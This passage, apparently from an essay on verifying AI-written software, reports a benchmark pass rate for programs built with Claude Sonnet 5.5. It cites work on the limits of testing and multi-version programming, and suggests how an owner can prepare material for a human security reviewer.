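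With Claude Sonnet 5.5, 92.1% of the programs from this system passed the benchmark's functional and security tests, so about one in 13 failed at least one test. The tasks were small and built around known weaknesses, and a whole website has many more places to attack.

Butler and Finelli argue that more tests and more versions of the program are not enough when a failure could kill someone. Knight and Leveson also advised against relying on multiple versions in crucial systems until there was more evidence.

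An owner who does pay for an expert can save the reviewer time by handing over the past cases, the rules that every output must obey, and her answers about unclear cases. The reviewer then doesn't have to work out what the program is for, and can concentrate on questions the owner can't answer by running it, such as who can read the customer records and what happens when somebody sends the program a malicious file.
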